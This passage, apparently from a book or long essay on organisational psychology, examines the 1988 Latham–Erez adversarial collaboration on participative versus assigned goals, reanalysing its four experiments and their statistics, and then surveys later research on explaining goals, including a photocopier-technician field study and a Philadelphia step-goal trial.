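Before collecting any data, Latham and Erez agreed on the measures and the wording of the instructions, so neither could later dismiss an unwelcome result by objecting to either. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses ran the sessions. This precaution mattered more than usual because the experimenter's manner was a possible cause of the conflicting results. An assistant who expected participation to work better might have been a little warmer to the people who had a say in their goals.

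Latham and Erez at first designed only two experiments, but agreed to run two more if they needed them.

### What the two had done differently

The meeting produced five possible explanations, one of which was the importance of the task. Latham had mostly studied people at work, or students who believed that their work mattered to somebody, as in the arithmetic experiment. Erez's participants had drawn up imaginary schedules or evaluated job descriptions, and may not have cared much how these turned out. If people commit to almost any reasonable goal when they think the task matters, participation in setting the goal can add little.

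The form of participation also differed, since only Erez had regularly used group discussion, with five or six people at a time. According to Castille, earlier research had found that people were more committed and performed better when a group set their goals than when they set them alone.

The two researchers had also given very different instructions to people with assigned goals. Latham's usual script began, "Thank you for agreeing to participate in this study." It named the company that had employed the researchers, explained what the company wanted and ended, "This goal is difficult but attainable." Erez's script reminded people that they had already practised the task, then continued, "you are asked to next attain a score of", followed by a number and the time allowed.

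Erez only told people their goal, while Latham also "sold" it to them, in the terms of the later dispute. His script thanked people, gave them a reason for the work and assured them that they could reach the goal. Any of these might have raised commitment without giving people a say in the goal. Both researchers called the result an assigned goal, so a reader of their papers would have assumed that they were comparing participation with the same thing.

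Another difference was that half of Erez's participants set a goal of their own before receiving one, whereas Latham's did not. Those who had set their own goal were less committed to the one that followed. Latham and Erez suspected that these people felt misled when a new goal replaced the one they had chosen, particularly if it was much higher, such as 16 for someone who had privately chosen 10.

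The last explanation from the meeting was cultural values. The joint experiments took place at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland, so they could not compare countries, but they could still test whether the dispute needed a cultural explanation. If American students produced both Latham's pattern of results and Erez's when only the procedure changed, the difference in procedure would be enough to explain the dispute.

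Three more differences emerged later, all of them in Erez's procedures:

- She had used a design with two phases in order to vary the difficulty of the goal.
- She had given instructions meant to raise self-efficacy, but only to people who helped set their goals.
- She had told people to reject goals they disagreed with.

The self-efficacy instructions are the most serious problem for Erez's earlier conclusions, because the participating group's greater commitment may have come from the encouragement rather than from having a say in their goals. The instruction to reject goals is easier to defend. It may have lowered commitment to assigned goals, but Erez needed some people to dislike their goals so that she could study the effects.

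Locke was struck by how much procedures could differ between researchers who were supposedly studying the same thing. Testing all eight differences together was impractical. Even with only two versions of each, covering every combination would require 256 groups, or 2,560 participants at ten per group. Latham and Erez had to choose, and they began with task importance and participation through group discussion.

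### Experiment 1: brainstorming

In the first experiment, 94 MBA students did a brainstorming task, the kind of task on which Latham and Saari had found no benefit from participation in 1979. The researchers described the task to some students as important and to others as unimportant. Each version had three goal conditions, including an assigned goal and a goal set through group discussion, which made six groups in a 2 by 3 design.

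Crossing the two factors lets researchers see whether one changes the effect of the other. If the explanation based on task importance was right, participation should matter more when the task seemed unimportant. An experiment in which every student thought the task important could not have tested that.

The goals also had to be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange when a whole group sets them. If some members can list twice as many ideas as others, no single number will be equally difficult for everyone. The researchers therefore had each group choose a multiplier, and used the same multiplier to calculate the assigned goals.

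If a group chose a ratio of 1.5, a member who had listed 8 ideas in a practice round would aim for 12, and one who had listed 12 would aim for 18. A student outside the group who had also listed 8 ideas would then be assigned a goal of 12. Both students would have to improve by half, but only the group member would have had any influence over the goal. Latham and Steele had used a similar ratio in the toy-assembly experiment.

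Commitment was high in every condition, with averages from 5.17 to 5.44. Neither having a say in the goal nor the importance of the task made much difference to commitment or performance.

This result also appears to favour Latham, but the experimenters' mistake in calculating goals weakens it. Because of the mistake, the researchers could not run the full factorial analysis, which considers both factors and their combination. They therefore lost the best test of whether the effect of participation depends on the importance of the task. They disclosed the mistake in the monograph, and Castille points out that such disclosure is uncommon in a journal article.

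Commitment varied little, which is another reason for caution. The MBA students seem to have committed to their goals as readily as the people in Latham's earlier experiments did, and the goals may not have been hard enough to make anyone want to abandon them.

### Experiment 2: harder goals

For the second experiment the researchers made the goals harder and recruited undergraduates instead of MBA students. They again varied the importance of the task and whether students had a say in the goal.

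This time, commitment averaged 4.00 among students who were assigned a goal for a task presented as unimportant, well below the averages of 5.81, 5.63 and 5.44 for the other three combinations of importance and goal-setting method. Students were committed to assigned goals if the task seemed important, and to goals they had a say in whether or not it did.

Going by these figures, having a say raised commitment by at least 1.44 points when the task seemed unimportant, and by no more than 0.37 points when it seemed important. Commitment appears to have fallen only when students had neither a purpose nor a say. This fits Hollenbeck and Klein's model, in which people commit to a goal partly because they find it attractive. A goal can be attractive because the work is useful or because the person chose it, and someone who has one of these reasons may not need the other.

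The result would also explain much of the earlier conflict. Latham's participants nearly always had a purpose, so participation could add little to their commitment. Erez's participants often had no obvious reason to care about an imaginary schedule, and a say in setting the goal may have given them one.

But all of this depends on one group's low average, and each group had only 9 or 10 people. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible for this kind of questionnaire, the true gap between the lowest group and the next lowest could be anything from about 0.3 to 2.6 points. In the first experiment, commitment had also stayed high when the task seemed unimportant and the goal was assigned. The second experiment's harder goals are the most likely reason for the difference, but it also used different students, so the comparison is loose.

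Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Latham could take this as support, since managers care mainly about performance and participation had not improved it. But the groups were far too small to settle the matter. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for an experimenter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and most effects in psychology are smaller than that. The uncommitted students could have done noticeably less work without the difference reaching significance.

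They may also have complied with the goal simply because someone was waiting for the answers.

The experiments on task importance and group discussion had not resolved the dispute, so the researchers ran two more to compare the instructions directly.

### Adversarial collaboration

Psychologists now call this method adversarial collaboration, a name that comes from Daniel Kahneman. In 2001 he published a joint experiment with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his work, and Barbara Mellers, who acted as arbiter. They presented the method as a new way to resolve scientific debates. Kahneman did not know that Latham, Erez and Locke had already used it. After Locke wrote to correct the claim, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) conceded in *Erratum* that the method, "though good, is not new" and apologised to all three.

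In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman recalls how hard it was to settle a dispute by experiment with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed a study whose result he thought she could not explain, and she agreed beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, and within minutes she found a way to reconcile it with her view. When she designed a test of his theory and the result went against him, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people become much cleverer when they have to explain an unwelcome result.

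His later protocol with Hertwig and Mellers allowed for this by requiring both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive. Each could then propose another experiment. Latham and Erez's agreement to run two more studies if necessary served much the same purpose, and the additional studies did prove necessary.

Kahneman also thought that researchers favour their own theories when they choose which experiments to run, usually without noticing. Latham and Erez, for example, had each settled on instructions that made their own result more likely, though there is no sign that either intended this. An adversary pushes for the experiments a researcher would rather avoid.

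Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects. The 1988 monograph was the earliest publication whose authors they contacted, but the replies are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether Latham, Erez or Locke took part. Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, but none thought it produced worse research. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances.

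Fewer had changed their minds, with about 34 per cent reporting some change of belief, 24 per cent reporting none, and the rest saying it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side, while five complained that their adversary had not changed their view enough. Researchers who lost may have been less willing to answer, but it is hard to believe that hardly any were wrong.

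The respondents recommended choosing an adversary who is open to learning something, involving an arbiter whom both sides trust, and writing down the predictions and methods before starting. Castille drew similar conditions from the 1988 monograph, adding that the two sides should not dislike each other and should be curious about why their findings conflict. This advice is sensible, but it comes almost entirely from collaborations that succeeded. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, including those behind one failed project, but only researchers who had finished or nearly finished their projects replied. Failed collaborations may also have had trusted arbiters and written down their predictions and methods.

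The two sides also need a disagreement that one experiment can address. Latham and Erez both made definite predictions about commitment and performance under the same instructions. Rival theories of consciousness often don't make predictions about the same experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from one such collaboration, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can end in a compromise. The experiment may then test only a peripheral claim, so failing it would be weak evidence against a theory.

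Even after a well-chosen test, the two sides can still disagree about what the result means. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) reports a study of 2,114 White Americans that tested whether indirect measures of racial attitudes predict discriminatory behavior. The indirect measures explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in behavior beyond what self-reports explained, while self-reports explained about 45 per cent. The collaborators accepted that these results could support both optimistic and pessimistic readings of how much the indirect measures matter.

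Another recent project used language models for some of the work that Latham, Erez and Locke had done in conversation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experimental designs, which the human researchers refined into two experiments. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community, and after seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. The researchers did not run a comparison without the models, so the camps might have converged just as much by talking to each other.

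## The experiments comparing a bare order, an explained order and group discussion

Latham and Erez's first two experiments had not tested the difference between their scripts. In the third, they gave students the same task and equally difficult goals but set the goals in three ways. Christopher Castille reports in his column for SIOP that each researcher designed two of the four joint studies and directed the other two. This made it hard for either of them to disown a result.

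### Experiment 3: one goal set in three ways

The 135 students drew up class schedules, the task on which Erez and her colleagues had found that participation raised acceptance. This made the experiment a demanding test of Latham's view. If people committed as strongly to an explained order as to a goal they had helped set, much of Erez's earlier finding probably arose because her assigned goals came without reasons.

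To hold difficulty constant, the researchers had every student work towards a goal of six times their score in a practice round. A student who had completed two schedules in practice, for example, had a goal of 12.

Students in the "tell" condition heard what score they had to reach and little else, much as in Erez's usual script. Those in the "tell and sell" condition also heard reasons to think they could reach it. Students in the participation condition discussed the goal in a group and agreed on it.

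The researchers added a second factor, taken from Erez's earlier procedure. Under each method, about half the students set a goal of their own before the experimenter introduced the one they were to work towards. This made six groups of 22 or 23 students.

If Erez's results had come entirely from her brief instructions, tell and sell should have produced as much commitment as participation, and tell should have produced less. If an explanation made no difference, the two kinds of assigned goal should have produced equal commitment, and participation should have produced more. If tell and sell had fallen in between, that would mean an explanation helped but having a say helped more.

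These are the average commitment scores, rounded to one decimal place:

| | Tell | Tell and sell | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student had first set a goal | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Student had not set a goal | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both groups together | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The bottom row looks like the in-between pattern, but the 1988 monograph concluded that tell and sell had done as well as participation. An error in one of the monograph's averages makes that conclusion look better supported than it was.

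### The misprinted average

The monograph gives the overall average for participation as 5.30, close to the 5.28 for tell and sell. But the two participation groups averaged 5.49 and 5.72, so their combined average can't be lower than 5.49. If the groups were about the same size, it should be about 5.60.

The mistake is more likely to be in the overall average than in one of the group averages. If 5.72 were a misprint for 5.12, for example, the overall average would indeed come to about 5.30, but setting a goal first would then have raised commitment slightly under participation and lowered it by almost a full point under tell and sell. By a rough calculation, a contrast that large would have produced a significant interaction between the two factors, with an F of about 5, above the 3.1 needed for significance, but the monograph reports none.

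Participation is ahead of tell and sell (the explained order) by 0.32 points if its average is 5.60, but by only 0.02 points if its average is 5.30. The 0.32-point lead would be nearly as large as the lead of tell and sell over tell (the bare order).

Neither gap is secure. The error term in the monograph's analysis, which is the variance that the experimental conditions leave unexplained, is 0.90. With 45 students per method, the standard error of a difference between two methods is the square root of 0.90 × 2/45, or 0.20. Dividing each difference by 0.20 gives its t value, which has to reach about 1.98 to be significant by the usual two-sided test. The following figures are arithmetic from the group averages and do not appear in the monograph:

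| Comparison | Difference in commitment | t | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell and sell minus tell | 0.36 | 1.8 | −0.04 to 0.76 |
| Participation minus tell and sell | 0.32 | 1.6 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| Participation minus tell | 0.68 | 3.4 | 0.28 to 1.08 |

Only the difference between participation and tell is significant. The monograph also reports a t of 2.45, which is too large for either of the smaller gaps. It probably comes from comparing tell with the other two methods combined, but that comparison gives about 3.0 with the recalculated average and about 2.1 with the printed one, so the exact source is unclear.

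The experiment therefore gives good evidence that students committed less to a goal they were simply told to reach than to one they had helped set. Erez had usually made this comparison, and the joint experiment reproduced her result with American students. The evidence is weaker for the collaboration's main conclusion, that an explanation raises commitment.

If an explanation really added 0.36 points, an experiment of this size, with 45 students per method, would produce a significant result less than half the time. Researchers would need about 110 students per method for an 80 per cent chance.

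The sample was also too small to show that participation and "tell and sell" were equally good. To show that, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference to ignore, then rule out anything larger. If they had chosen half a point, they could not have ruled out a larger difference, because the data are compatible with an advantage of 0.72 for participation. With the printed average of 5.30, they could have, because the gap would have been only 0.02, so a reader who relies on that figure will find the claim of equality much more convincing than it should be.

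Group discussion adds another uncertainty because students who discuss a goal together influence each other, so their answers carry less information than the same number of separate answers. For example, if the 45 students in the participation condition met in groups of five, they would hold only nine discussions. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between answers within a group, they would provide about as much information as 25 independent students. The t for participation against tell would then fall from 3.4 to about 2.9, which is still significant. The t for participation against tell and sell would fall from 1.6 to about 1.4.

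Even the secure difference is moderate. Students' commitment scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the participation condition would be more committed than one from the tell condition about 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the method made no difference. For tell and sell against tell, the figure would be 61 per cent. A bare order lowered commitment somewhat on average, but many students who received one were still more committed than students who had helped set their goals.

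### Students who already had a goal

The effect of an explanation seems to have depended on whether students had already chosen a goal. Among those who had not, the tell-and-sell group averaged about 0.7 points more than the tell group and matched the participation group, as Latham would have predicted.

Among students who had first set their own goal, explaining the assigned goal did not help, but giving students a say in the goal did. Commitment averaged 4.81 and 4.85 for the two kinds of assigned goal and 5.49 for participation. This is closer to what Erez would have predicted.

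The difference between the two patterns could be due to chance, since the interaction was not significant. The advantage of an explanation was about 0.7 points larger among students without a prior goal, with a standard error of about 0.4. Each group had only 22 or 23 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real interaction.

The pattern is at least plausible. The explanation gave reasons why the student could reach the goal. A student who had just settled on 10 schedules had already judged what was realistic, and now had to accept a stranger's opinion that 18 was realistic too. A student with no figure in mind had no earlier judgment to revise. In a discussion, students could compare estimates and change their minds without simply being overruled. In Lewin's terms, students who had already chosen their own goals may have "frozen" on them before the experimenter mentioned another.

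Students who had set a goal beforehand were less committed overall than those who had not (about 5.05 against 5.5). Castille, summarising the results for SIOP, writes that setting one affected commitment but not performance.

Latham and Erez had treated the prior goal as an oddity of Erez's procedure, likely to make people feel misled. Asking students for a goal and then replacing it probably did seem odd in this experiment. But experienced employees usually have some idea of what they can do before a manager gives them a target. A sales representative who expects to sell 40 policies next quarter resembles the students in the upper row of the table more than those in the lower row, even if nobody has asked her to write the number down. If the pattern is real, explaining a target of 60 to her may achieve much less than explaining it to a new recruit.

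### What the explanation was about

Experiment 3 tested only part of Latham's usual script. Students in the tell and sell condition were told why the goal was reachable, but not why the schedules mattered. Nobody needed the schedules, and these students had no more reason than the others to think anybody did.

Later summaries often blur this distinction. In 2002, Locke and Latham wrote in *American Psychologist* that an assigned goal is as effective as a jointly set one if the person learns its purpose or rationale. A manager could reasonably take this as advice to tell employees what the work is for, and the low commitment in Experiment 2 among students with an assigned goal and an unimportant task gives that advice some support. But no group in Experiment 3 heard why the task was worth doing. That experiment instead supports giving employees grounds for believing that they can reach the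 goal.

Latham could argue that the test was conservative because it left out parts of his script. If explaining why the goal was reachable brought the tell-and-sell results about halfway from tell to participation, adding courtesy and a real purpose might have closed the remaining gap. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test that condition.

Explaining why a goal is reachable should work by raising self-efficacy. In Experiment 3, self-efficacy and performance each differed among the three methods only for students of low ability.

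This makes sense if reassurance mainly helps people who doubt themselves. A student who found the practice round easy could work out that the goal was within reach, whatever the experimenter said. A student who struggled may have been daunted by a goal of six times her practice score, even though everyone's goal was set at the same multiple. An experimenter who explained why the goal was realistic could reassure her, as could classmates who thought they could reach theirs.

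This result also comes from only part of a small sample. If half the students counted as low in ability, each method had only about 22 of them. Researchers who look separately at strong and weak students have two chances to find a difference, and differences that appear in only one subgroup often don't replicate.

If the result is right, however, confidence can't explain a general rise in commitment, because the more able students did not become more confident. Explanation may have raised commitment mainly among the less able students, or the students may have responded to being treated as people who deserved reasons. The second possibility would fit Likert's principle of supportive relationships better than a theory about confidence.

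A less interesting possibility is that the questionnaire partly measured how attainable the goal seemed, as others from this period did.

The performance results also limit how much a manager should conclude. In the same 2002 article, Locke and Latham wrote that people perform significantly worse after a terse order than with a goal they helped set. In Experiment 3, this could be true only of the low-ability students, because the others completed about as many schedules whichever method the experimenter used.

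One reason may be that the work took place in a single supervised session. An only moderately committed student could keep working until the time ran out, because she had little else to do. Lower commitment would be more likely to affect output on a project lasting months, where people have many chances to put the work off or quietly settle for less.

### Experiment 4: permission to refuse

The fourth experiment was much smaller, with 28 students. The researchers told students they could reject their goals, much as Erez had done in her earlier work. They compared a bare order with group discussion and dropped the explained order.

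They also used two phases, with a harder goal in the second, as Erez had done to vary difficulty. Students in the participating groups refused the harder goal, so the second phase compared people who had been assigned a hard goal with people who had an easier goal they had been willing to accept.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the second goal was 16 schedules, but the participating groups would accept only 12. Commitment averages 4.5 among students assigned 16 and 5.5 among those who agreed on 12. If people lose 0.2 points of commitment for each extra schedule, the difference between the goals accounts for 0.8 of the one-point gap, and having a say accounts for 0.2. If they lose only 0.05 points per schedule, having a say accounts for 0.8. To find out which is right, the researchers would have needed a group assigned 12, which they did not have.

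The performance results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Participating students might work harder because they were more committed, but their lower goal might also reduce their effort. The two effects could cancel out, so equal output would not show that participation had made no difference.

Participation led to lower goals in Experiment 4, although it had led to higher ones among Latham's loggers and engineers. The obvious explanation is that the students had just heard that they could say no, whereas a logger who agreed on a target with his supervisor had some reason to look ambitious.

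The refusals also reveal a flaw in how the experiment measured reluctance, because the same reluctance could appear as a lower goal in one condition and as lower commitment in the other. Imagine two students who both think that 16 is too many. One is in a discussion group where others agree with her, and the group settles on 12. She then says truthfully that she is committed to her goal. The other student is assigned 16 and has nobody to discuss it with. Rejecting it would mean doing so alone, in front of an experimenter, so he more likely keeps the goal and reports low commitment to it.

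Once the goals were different, Experiment 4 could not test the question in the original dispute, which was whether people commit more strongly to the same goal when they have had a say in it. One could defend the refusals as a genuine effect of participation, but then the experiment measured what groups do with the power to refuse. People who have a real say can use it to turn a goal down, and an experimenter who stops them has given them less than a full say. Employers might even prefer an open refusal, since they would learn that a target is unrealistic before they start to depend on it.

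With only 28 students, the study could not have tested this well anyway. If they had been split equally, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in commitment only if that difference was at least about 1.1 standard deviations. In Experiment 3, the difference between the participation and tell conditions was only about 0.7. The participating half would also have formed only two or three discussion groups of Erez's usual size, so one forceful student could have influenced much of the result.

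### What the three authors agreed on

Latham, Erez and Locke agreed that differences in procedure were enough to explain the conflicting results. The main difference was that Erez had assigned goals with brief instructions ("tell"), while Latham had also given reasons for them ("tell and sell"). Neither Latham nor Erez had reported false results, and there was no need to assume that Israelis and Americans respond to goals in fundamentally different ways.

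They sorted the remaining explanations by what each had affected. According to the SIOP column, task importance, group discussion, cultural values and the two-phase design had little or no effect on either commitment or performance. Four other factors affected commitment but not performance:

- how difficult the goal was
- whether people had set their own goal first
- whether the experimenter gave instructions meant to raise self-efficacy
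- whether the experimenter told people to reject goals they disliked

It is surprising to find goal difficulty on this list, because goal-setting theory's central claim is that harder goals raise performance. A likely explanation is that harder goals in these experiments also lowered commitment, which would have offset some of the benefit. The experiments were also small, so "no effect on performance" often meant only that they had not detected one. The same caution applies to the three other factors on the list, and to task importance, which did seem to affect commitment in Experiment 2 when students had no say in the goal.

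The monograph ended with a separate commentary from each author. Latham called the collaboration "science at its best". Erez thought the method was as important as the answer, because other researchers with a dispute could follow the same procedure. In the commentaries, they still disagreed about what the results meant.

### Confounds or boundary conditions

Latham regarded the features of Erez's procedure as confounds, differences whose effects she had mistaken for the effect of participation. Once the researchers removed them and gave people a proper explanation, participation had no particular advantage in motivating people. Locke largely agreed with him about motivation but thought participation might have cognitive benefits.

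Erez regarded the same features as boundary conditions. She concluded from the experiments that participation matters when goals are very difficult, when people already have goals of their own, when nobody explains the assigned goal or when people feel free to reject it. Such circumstances are common outside the laboratory, so she saw no reason to call her earlier findings mistaken.

Strictly speaking, a confound is something that differs between the groups a researcher is comparing. By this definition, Latham was right that the self-efficacy instructions were a confound, because Erez had given them only to people who helped set their goals.

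Erez had half her participants set a goal before either an assigned or a participatively set one. Because this happened under both methods, it could not by itself create a difference between them, but it could make an existing difference larger or smaller, as a boundary condition does. The same is true of goal difficulty when both groups have the same goal, and of permission to reject goals when both groups receive it. Most of the listed factors therefore fit Erez's description better than Latham's.

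The brief "tell" instructions are harder to classify. People in a group discussion hear what others think they can achieve and why, which gives them some of the information that the "tell" instructions leave out. Comparing the two therefore changes both people's say in the goal and the information they get, which is what Latham objected to. But if participation normally includes giving people reasons, a comparison that holds the reasons constant leaves out part of its effect. A manager who holds a team meeting instead of sending a terse memo also changes both the say people have and what they are told.

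### Which behavior was artificial

Latham and Erez also disagreed about how people normally react to an assigned goal. Latham found it artificial to tell people to reject goals, since inviting them to refuse produces refusals that would not otherwise have occurred. Few managers tell their staff that they may turn down a target.

Erez thought that laboratory volunteers were artificially compliant because students who agree to take part in a study want to be helpful and will accept nearly any goal from a polite experimenter. Permission to reject the goal removes some of the pressure to agree and lets students show what they really think. If Erez was right, the uniformly high acceptance in Latham's student experiments reflected politeness as much as commitment.

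Well-known evidence on how volunteers behave in experiments supports her. In 1962, the American psychiatrist Martin Orne described his attempts to find a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. He gave them piles of addition sheets and had them tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They kept going for several hours. If volunteers will do that, their willingness to accept a goal of 12 class schedules is weak evidence of how employees would react to a target they disliked.

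Some student volunteers in Latham's arithmetic experiment did not accept their goals, although nobody had invited them to refuse. Many of Latham's other participants were loggers, typists and engineers doing their normal jobs, so politeness towards an experimenter can't explain why they went along with assigned goals. However, they depended on their supervisors for pay and promotion, which gave them a different reason to comply.

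Employees also don't need a researcher's permission to reject a manager's decision, as the pressers at the Harwood pajama factory showed. But the pressers were objecting to a new job and piece rate, and a moderate production target is less likely to provoke such resistance.

So whether people naturally accept or reject a goal depends on the setting. Latham's procedure is probably a better guide to a routine target in an office where people trust their manager, and Erez's to a demanding goal that people can drop unnoticed. The joint experiments could not establish how often each situation occurs.

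The experiments also did not compare explained goals with jointly set goals among people who knew they could refuse, which would have tested the disagreement most directly. Latham proposed a good explanation as the remedy for low commitment, and Erez objected that people in Latham's studies did not feel free to refuse. Experiment 3 included explained goals but gave students no special permission to reject them, while Experiment 4 gave that permission but had no explained goals.

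## Later trials of explained, shared and self-chosen goals

Latham and Erez had compared assigning a goal with an explanation to setting one through group discussion, but none of their groups both helped set a goal and heard the experimenter's reasons for it. They therefore couldn't tell whether reasons still add anything when people have a say. The psychologists Li and Butler tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2004. Some participants had a say in the goal and others received an assigned one. The researchers gave reasons for the goal to only some participants in each group.

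Giving people reasons for a goal raised their commitment most when the goal was assigned. This fits the second joint experiment, in which either explaining the goal's purpose or giving people a say in it seemed to be enough. Another possible explanation is that people who had a say were already near the top of the commitment scale, so reasons could raise their scores only a little.

Li and Butler also examined how participation and reasons might raise commitment. They expected participation to work by increasing procedural justice, which is the perceived fairness of the decision process, including whether the people affected get a hearing. They expected reasons to work by increasing interactional justice, which is the perceived fairness of how the person in charge treats others, including whether she explains herself honestly. The results supported only the prediction about reasons.

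This suggests that people who hear reasons commit more strongly partly because they feel decently treated, much as Latham argued, drawing on Likert's principle of supportive relationships. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that reasons increase commitment, because people who like the goal anyway may rate the experimenter as fairer.

### Four kinds of explanation

"Giving reasons" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital manager wants a ward clerk to send 40 discharge letters a day. She can tell him that family doctors can't adjust a patient's medicines until the letter arrives, which gives the task a purpose. She can tell him that the clerk upstairs sends 42 with the same software, which makes the goal look attainable. She can explain that every ward has the same target per bed, which makes the request look fair. Or she can just ask politely and admit that the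 work is tedious, which changes her tone but tells him nothing about the letters or the target.

In Hollenbeck and Klein's model, explaining a goal's purpose should make it more attractive to the clerk, and evidence that it is attainable should make him expect to succeed. Fairness and tone affect more how he sees his manager, so they may matter little if he already trusts her. One kind of explanation can also weaken the effect of another. Telling a nervous clerk how much depends on his letters, for example, might make him less confident of sending 40.

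The joint experiments had varied purpose and attainability, but not fairness or tone.

### Reasons for doing a dull task

Most experiments on explaining a goal's purpose come from another line of research, based on self-determination theory. This theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Researchers who use it study internalization, in which a person adopts an outside demand as their own. Someone who has internalized a goal is probably committed to it, but people can also be committed to a goal they haven't internalized, for example because they fear losing their job.

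*Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1994 experiment in which Deci and his colleagues gave university students a boring task. They varied how many of three things the students got: a reason the task was useful, inviting rather than controlling language, and an acknowledgment that they might not enjoy it. The more of these the students got, the more they persisted in a later period when they were free to stop. But the result is mainly about the combination, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the stated reason and how much from the tone.

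In 2008, Hyungshim Jang tested the effect of a reason by itself. She gave 136 undergraduates an uninteresting 20-minute statistics lesson and told only some of them why it was worth their effort. Those students were more engaged and understood the concepts better. The difference in engagement grew after the first five minutes, because engagement fell among the students who had heard no reason.

In 2017, Steingut, Patall and Trimble pooled 23 experiments on giving people a rationale for a task. According to a summary by Vansteenkiste and colleagues, including Patall, a rationale had medium-sized effects on how autonomous people felt and how much they valued the task, and small positive effects on engagement and performance. The effect on engagement was larger when the task was dull, and also when the experimenter acknowledged that people might dislike it.

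Rationales also made people feel slightly less competent, although few of the experiments measured this. In the joint Latham–Erez experiments, "tell and sell" gave students grounds for confidence, whereas a rationale in this literature usually explains why a task is worth doing. If the finding is right, a manager who applies those experiments by talking at length about a project's importance may make her staff value it more but feel less confident, and should probably also explain why they can do it.

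A bad reason can also do harm. In one study that Vansteenkiste and colleagues discuss, students in a physical education class heard only that a new exercise was "important for their future". They felt more internal pressure, such as guilt, but did not come to value the exercise. In another, people who heard that reading about recycling would save money and help the community were less involved and performed worse than people who heard only about the community. So adding reasons does not always help and could backfire.

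Pooling experiments also hides differences between rationales. Steingut, Patall and Trimble found that rationales respecting people's autonomy worked better than controlling ones. For example, "You need this to pass the test" gives a student a reason, but mostly emphasizes that someone else is in charge.

The table shows what the researchers changed in each experiment, which is often less than the word "rationale" suggests.

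| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second joint experiment (1988) | Importance of the task | Purpose |
| Third joint experiment (1988) | Grounds for thinking the goal reachable | Attainability |
| Deci and colleagues (1994) | Usefulness of the task, inviting language, acknowledgment of dislike | Purpose and tone |
| Li and Butler (2004) | Reasons for the goal | Several possible; perceived fairness measured, not varied |
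| Jang (2008) | Reason for making an effort | Purpose |

None of these researchers varied the fairness of the request separately. Jang and Deci's team gave reasons for doing a task, but not for setting the goal at a particular level. A student can be persuaded that statistics is useful and still think that 20 problems in 20 minutes is unreasonable.

### The photocopier technicians

The case for participation looks stronger in a study of a Dutch workplace. Kleingeld, van Tuijl and Algera (2004), in *Participation in the design of performance management systems*, introduced a new way of measuring performance in the field service department of a photocopier supplier. They used ProMES, a method in which a work unit normally agrees on its objectives, chooses indicators of how well it is meeting them and then gets regular feedback on those indicators.

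Some technicians helped design the system, others received a finished system and an explanation of its merits, and a control group got neither. Once the technicians began getting feedback on their own results, performance rose in both experimental groups compared with the control group, but significantly more among those who had helped design the system. Those technicians were also more satisfied with the programme and found the feedback more useful.

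This reverses the usual reading of the joint experiments, that a good explanation does as well as participation. Kleingeld and his colleagues argued that the earlier experiments had tested a weak kind of participation. When an issue is sensitive and important, they thought, participation works better than tell and sell if it is formal, long-lasting and direct, and gives employees a lot of influence. A student who spends ten minutes discussing how many class schedules to complete is directly involved, but the discussion is short and informal, the student doesn't have much influence, and the outcome matters little.

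Measuring individual performance is a sensitive issue. If a company counts repairs per day, for example, a technician whose district has the oldest machines will look slow however hard he works, and courteous explanation will not change that. If he helps design the measure, he can ask that it account for the age of the machines, and he may then trust the result.

But in that example he has also improved the measure. The technicians who took part may have worked harder because they felt more committed, or because they received more accurate feedback. In a later survey of 95 employees and 88 of their managers, employees who had helped develop performance measures performed better, and the perceived quality of the measures partly explained the link. The Dutch experiment is therefore good evidence for involving people in designing such a system, but not for any particular effect on commitment.

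It was also a quasi-experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign each technician to a condition, so the groups could have differed in their managers, customers or morale before it began. The technicians also had a say in what the company would measure, while Latham and Erez had argued about who chooses the level of a goal. Latham could accept the Dutch result and still maintain that a reasonable assigned target works as well as a jointly set one once everybody trusts the measure.

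### Step goals in Philadelphia

A larger trial compared assigned goals with goals that people chose themselves. For *Effect of Goal-Setting Approaches Within a Gamification Intervention to Increase Physical Activity*, Patel, Bachireddy and colleagues (2021) recruited 500 adults with cardiovascular disease, or a raised risk of it, from poorer neighbourhoods in and around Philadelphia. All participants wore a step counter. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group with no goal or to one of four groups that played a game based on daily step goals.

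According to Physician's Weekly, a medical news outlet, players began each week with 70 points and lost 10 for every day they missed their goal. Anyone with at least 40 points at the end of the week went up a level, so a player could miss three days and still advance. Everyone else went down a level.

Two of the groups were assigned a goal of 2,000 steps a day above each person's starting level. People in the other two chose an increase of between 1,000 and 3,000 steps and could change it within that range at any time. One group of each kind had to aim for the full goal from the first day, while the other worked up to it over eight weeks. Someone with an assigned goal who started at 6,000 steps a day would either aim for 8,000 immediately or raise her daily target by about 250 steps each week until it reached 8,000.

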